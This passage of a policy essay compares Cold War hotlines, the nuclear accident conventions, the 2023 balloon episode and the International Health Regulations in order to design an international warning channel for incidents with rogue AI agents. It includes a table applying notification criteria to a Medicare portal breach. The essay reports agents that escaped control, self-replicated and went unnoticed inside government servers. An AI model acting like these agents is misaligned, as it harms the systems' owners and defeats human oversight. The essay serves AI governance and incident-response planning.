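A warning is useful because an accident and an attack can look the same to the victim. In RAND's exercise with rogue agents, the players' advice ranged from working with China to preparing for war with it, depending on who they thought was responsible. If Beijing had called within the first hour to say that one of its laboratories had lost control of an agent, and had sent the network addresses the agent was using, the Americans could have checked that account before choosing a response.

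A government may still have good reasons to stay silent. A warning reveals to the rival what the country's laboratories can build and how badly they guard it. It can also support a later claim that the government neglected its duty of due diligence. If the incident began with the government's own spying operation, a warning could expose that too. The company responsible may also not have told its government, which then cannot send a warning even if the communication line works perfectly.

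A government may also disbelieve a warning, since a state that attacked deliberately would call it an accident too. Rivals have little trust in each other, so I think the better remedy is for the sender to include details that the receiver can check alone, such as the addresses of infected servers, samples of the agent's code, or the flaw it uses to get in. An American official who finds those traces in American networks has evidence of the intrusion, whatever he thinks of the sender's motives. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

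### The Washington–Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963 to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August. The line used teleprinters rather than telephones, and each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate and think. Operators tested the line every hour.

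The hotline's first serious use came in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. The American navy sent aircraft towards it, in waters that Soviet ships were watching. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviets that the planes were only going to investigate, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that he had passed the message on to Egypt. An AI incident channel would serve almost exactly the same purpose. Johnson's message was short, it arrived before the Soviets had to decide what the planes were doing, and they could check it by watching the planes.

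The hotline did not ensure that leaders told the truth. In December 1979, President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter said publicly that this was untrue.

In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The owner of the weapon also had to try to make it harmless, and each side had to warn the other if its early-warning systems detected unidentified objects. Governments could copy most of this agreement for AI. "Unauthorised" describes a rogue agent well, and "unexplained" would let a state report an incident before it knows whose agent caused it.

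Rival states could not easily reproduce for AI the conditions behind the 1971 US-Soviet agreement to warn each other of nuclear accidents. That agreement involved only two governments, and both knew where their weapons were. But private companies hold most AI models, and nobody knows where all the copies of an open-weight model are.

A notice can also reach a government without reaching the right people. Norway told Russia weeks in advance about the launch of a rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but nobody told the Russian radar crews. When they detected the rocket on 25 January 1995, it resembled an American missile, and President Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to order a nuclear launch.

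In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange notices about cyber incidents through the centres they already used for nuclear messages. In the best-known message, sent on 31 October 2016, the Obama administration warned Russia against interfering in the American election. The message was an accusation, which Russia denied. I know of no public case in which either country used the centres to admit that one of its own operations had gone wrong.

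### An unanswered call in 2023

China and the United States already have a telephone line between their defence ministries, but it failed during the balloon crisis of 2023. A Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January and drifted across the country. China gave no public explanation until Americans had seen the balloon from the ground and the Pentagon had announced that it was tracking it. On 3 February Beijing expressed regret and said the wind had blown a civilian weather balloon off course. American officials called it a spy balloon, and a fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

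The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused. Its defence ministry later said that the Americans' decision to shoot the balloon down had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Both parts of this episode apply to AI. China's explanation was late and self-serving, so few people in Washington believed any of it, though some of it may have been true. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, said that September that the balloon had collected no intelligence over the United States and that strong winds could have pushed it there. An explanation on 28 January would have been far more useful than one on 3 February, but it might have embarrassed China if the balloon was built for spying.

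The refusal reflects a difference in how the two governments see such lines. American officials tend to treat them as a safety device that should be most reliable when relations are worst. Chinese officials have often treated them as part of the relationship, to be withdrawn when the other side misbehaves. China suspended several military contacts after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and restored them only after Biden met Xi in November 2023. A channel that depends on good relations would have worked in the autumn of 2026, but it might not work while AI agents are shutting down hospitals and legislators are demanding an explanation.

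Automatic messages might be more likely than calls between ministers to continue during a dispute. A computer emergency team that sends its counterpart a list of infected addresses every morning doesn't need anyone's permission to send it during a crisis, though a minister could still order it to stop. China's team worked with Microsoft on this routine basis in 2011 and 2012.

### After Chernobyl

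A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing abroad until the evening of 28 April, nearly 68 hours later, after a Swedish nuclear power station had detected the fallout. States then quickly adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign it.

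The convention fills in most of what the AI channel leaves open:

- A state must give notice of an accident at a nuclear facility or activity if radioactive material has escaped, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".
- It must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. The notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident, and details such as the likely cause and the weather follow as they come in.
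- Every member names a contact point, and the agency keeps its own open around the clock.

A companion treaty adopted the same day covers requests for help. Neither treaty depends on who was at fault. The duty to notify does not cover weapons accidents, although the five main nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily.

The record since then is mixed. Accidents that meet the test are rare, so governments have had few chances to follow or break the rule. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Japan contacted the agency within hours, though other governments complained that it gave too little information. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature, but no country reported a release. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing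 plant at Mayak. Russia denied that the plant was the source. The levels in Europe were harmless, so even a state that admitted the release could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

If a state decides for itself whether an incident requires a warning, it can choose to hide the incident. Self-reporting worked tolerably for radiation because neighbours can measure the air, so a state that hides a big accident will be found out within days, as the Soviet Union was. Rogue agents leave no such trace for neighbours to measure. Services Australia did not notice a rogue agent in its own server, and a government deciding whether to report one would know that it might well get away with saying nothing.

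Chernobyl also shows that states often write such agreements only after a disaster. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, so part of the technical work was already done, but states did not agree to binding rules until after the accident had spread fallout across Europe.

### When does an incident need other governments?

The most developed published test for when to raise an international alarm comes from public health. The *International Health Regulations* (2005), which governments revised after China was slow to report SARS, require a country to notify the World Health Organization of an outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: the impact is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk of international spread, and there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.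 The country has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to report it.

The table adapts these criteria to AI agents and applies them to the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The other two columns cover the Canadian hospital from the five-country example and an early outbreak that has not yet caused any damage, both invented.

| Question | Medicare portal | Canadian hospital | Agents copying themselves across home devices |
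|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm serious? | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of spread to more countries? | No | Only if the agent copies itself | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk that others will cut off trade or internet traffic? | No | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Clear yes answers | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Must the government notify others? | No | Yes | Yes |

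The Medicare breach falls one criterion short, because the harm was minor and the agent was not spreading. The American proposal of September would also have excluded it, since its threshold is national security, and so would the nuclear convention, which requires that an incident be significant for another state.

The result changes if the third question is taken to mean whether the incident has crossed a border, since the agent plainly did. But then almost every hacking case would count, and officials would soon stop reading the notices. The result may also change if OpenAI's accidents of that summer count as one event, because the agents reached systems in Australia, the United States and Germany. The answer to the second question will also eventually change from yes to no, because after a dozen such breaches another would no longer be unexpected.

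Yet Australia obviously wanted to know. A sensible scheme would probably have two levels, with an urgent alert for any incident that passes the test and a routine notice to the affected country for any that doesn't. If the health rules' deadlines had run from 12 August, when OpenAI had recorded the breach, Australia would have heard by about 15 August instead of 10 September. But those deadlines start when a government learns of an event, so a national law would first have to require the company to tell its own government.

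Plans for loss-of-control emergencies have a much higher threshold. Gruetzemacher's plan covers cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That threshold is reasonable for alerting a president but far too high for a first warning. The test should include the risk of spread because, as the third column of the table shows, this catches the outbreak while the damage is still trivial.

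Chinese proposals favour broad institutions over a direct line between two states. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 calls for sharing information about threats and for mechanisms to handle emergencies. A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi asked for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes. Unlike the health rules, the plan sets no numerical or yes-or-no trigger. China also tends to prefer doing such work through bodies in which every state has a seat. This would include the smaller countries that host servers, but it would slow agreement.

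### Britain's Manchester Compact

A direct line between the United States and China would not have warned Australia, Canada or Singapore. Britain has proposed a wider agreement. In a speech on 30 November 2026, published by his office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

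The G20 is a promising size and includes the United States, China, Russia and India, and most of the countries with large data centres. In the five-country example, South Korea, Brazil and Canada are members and Poland is represented through the European Union, but Singapore, where the server was, is not a member. The G20 also has no permanent staff, so some other body would have to keep the list of contacts and answer calls.

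The Compact has only headings so far, and the one on incidents will be the hardest to turn into text. Trump said in Shenzhen, eleven days before Burnham's speech, that he opposed global regulation of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he feared it would hamper innovation. A duty to tell other governments about an accident would not restrict anyone's research, and Trump has already accepted the idea with China. Burnham's negotiators would do well to ask for this duty first, with written terms for whom to contact and what triggers a warning, and leave the principles about human control for later.
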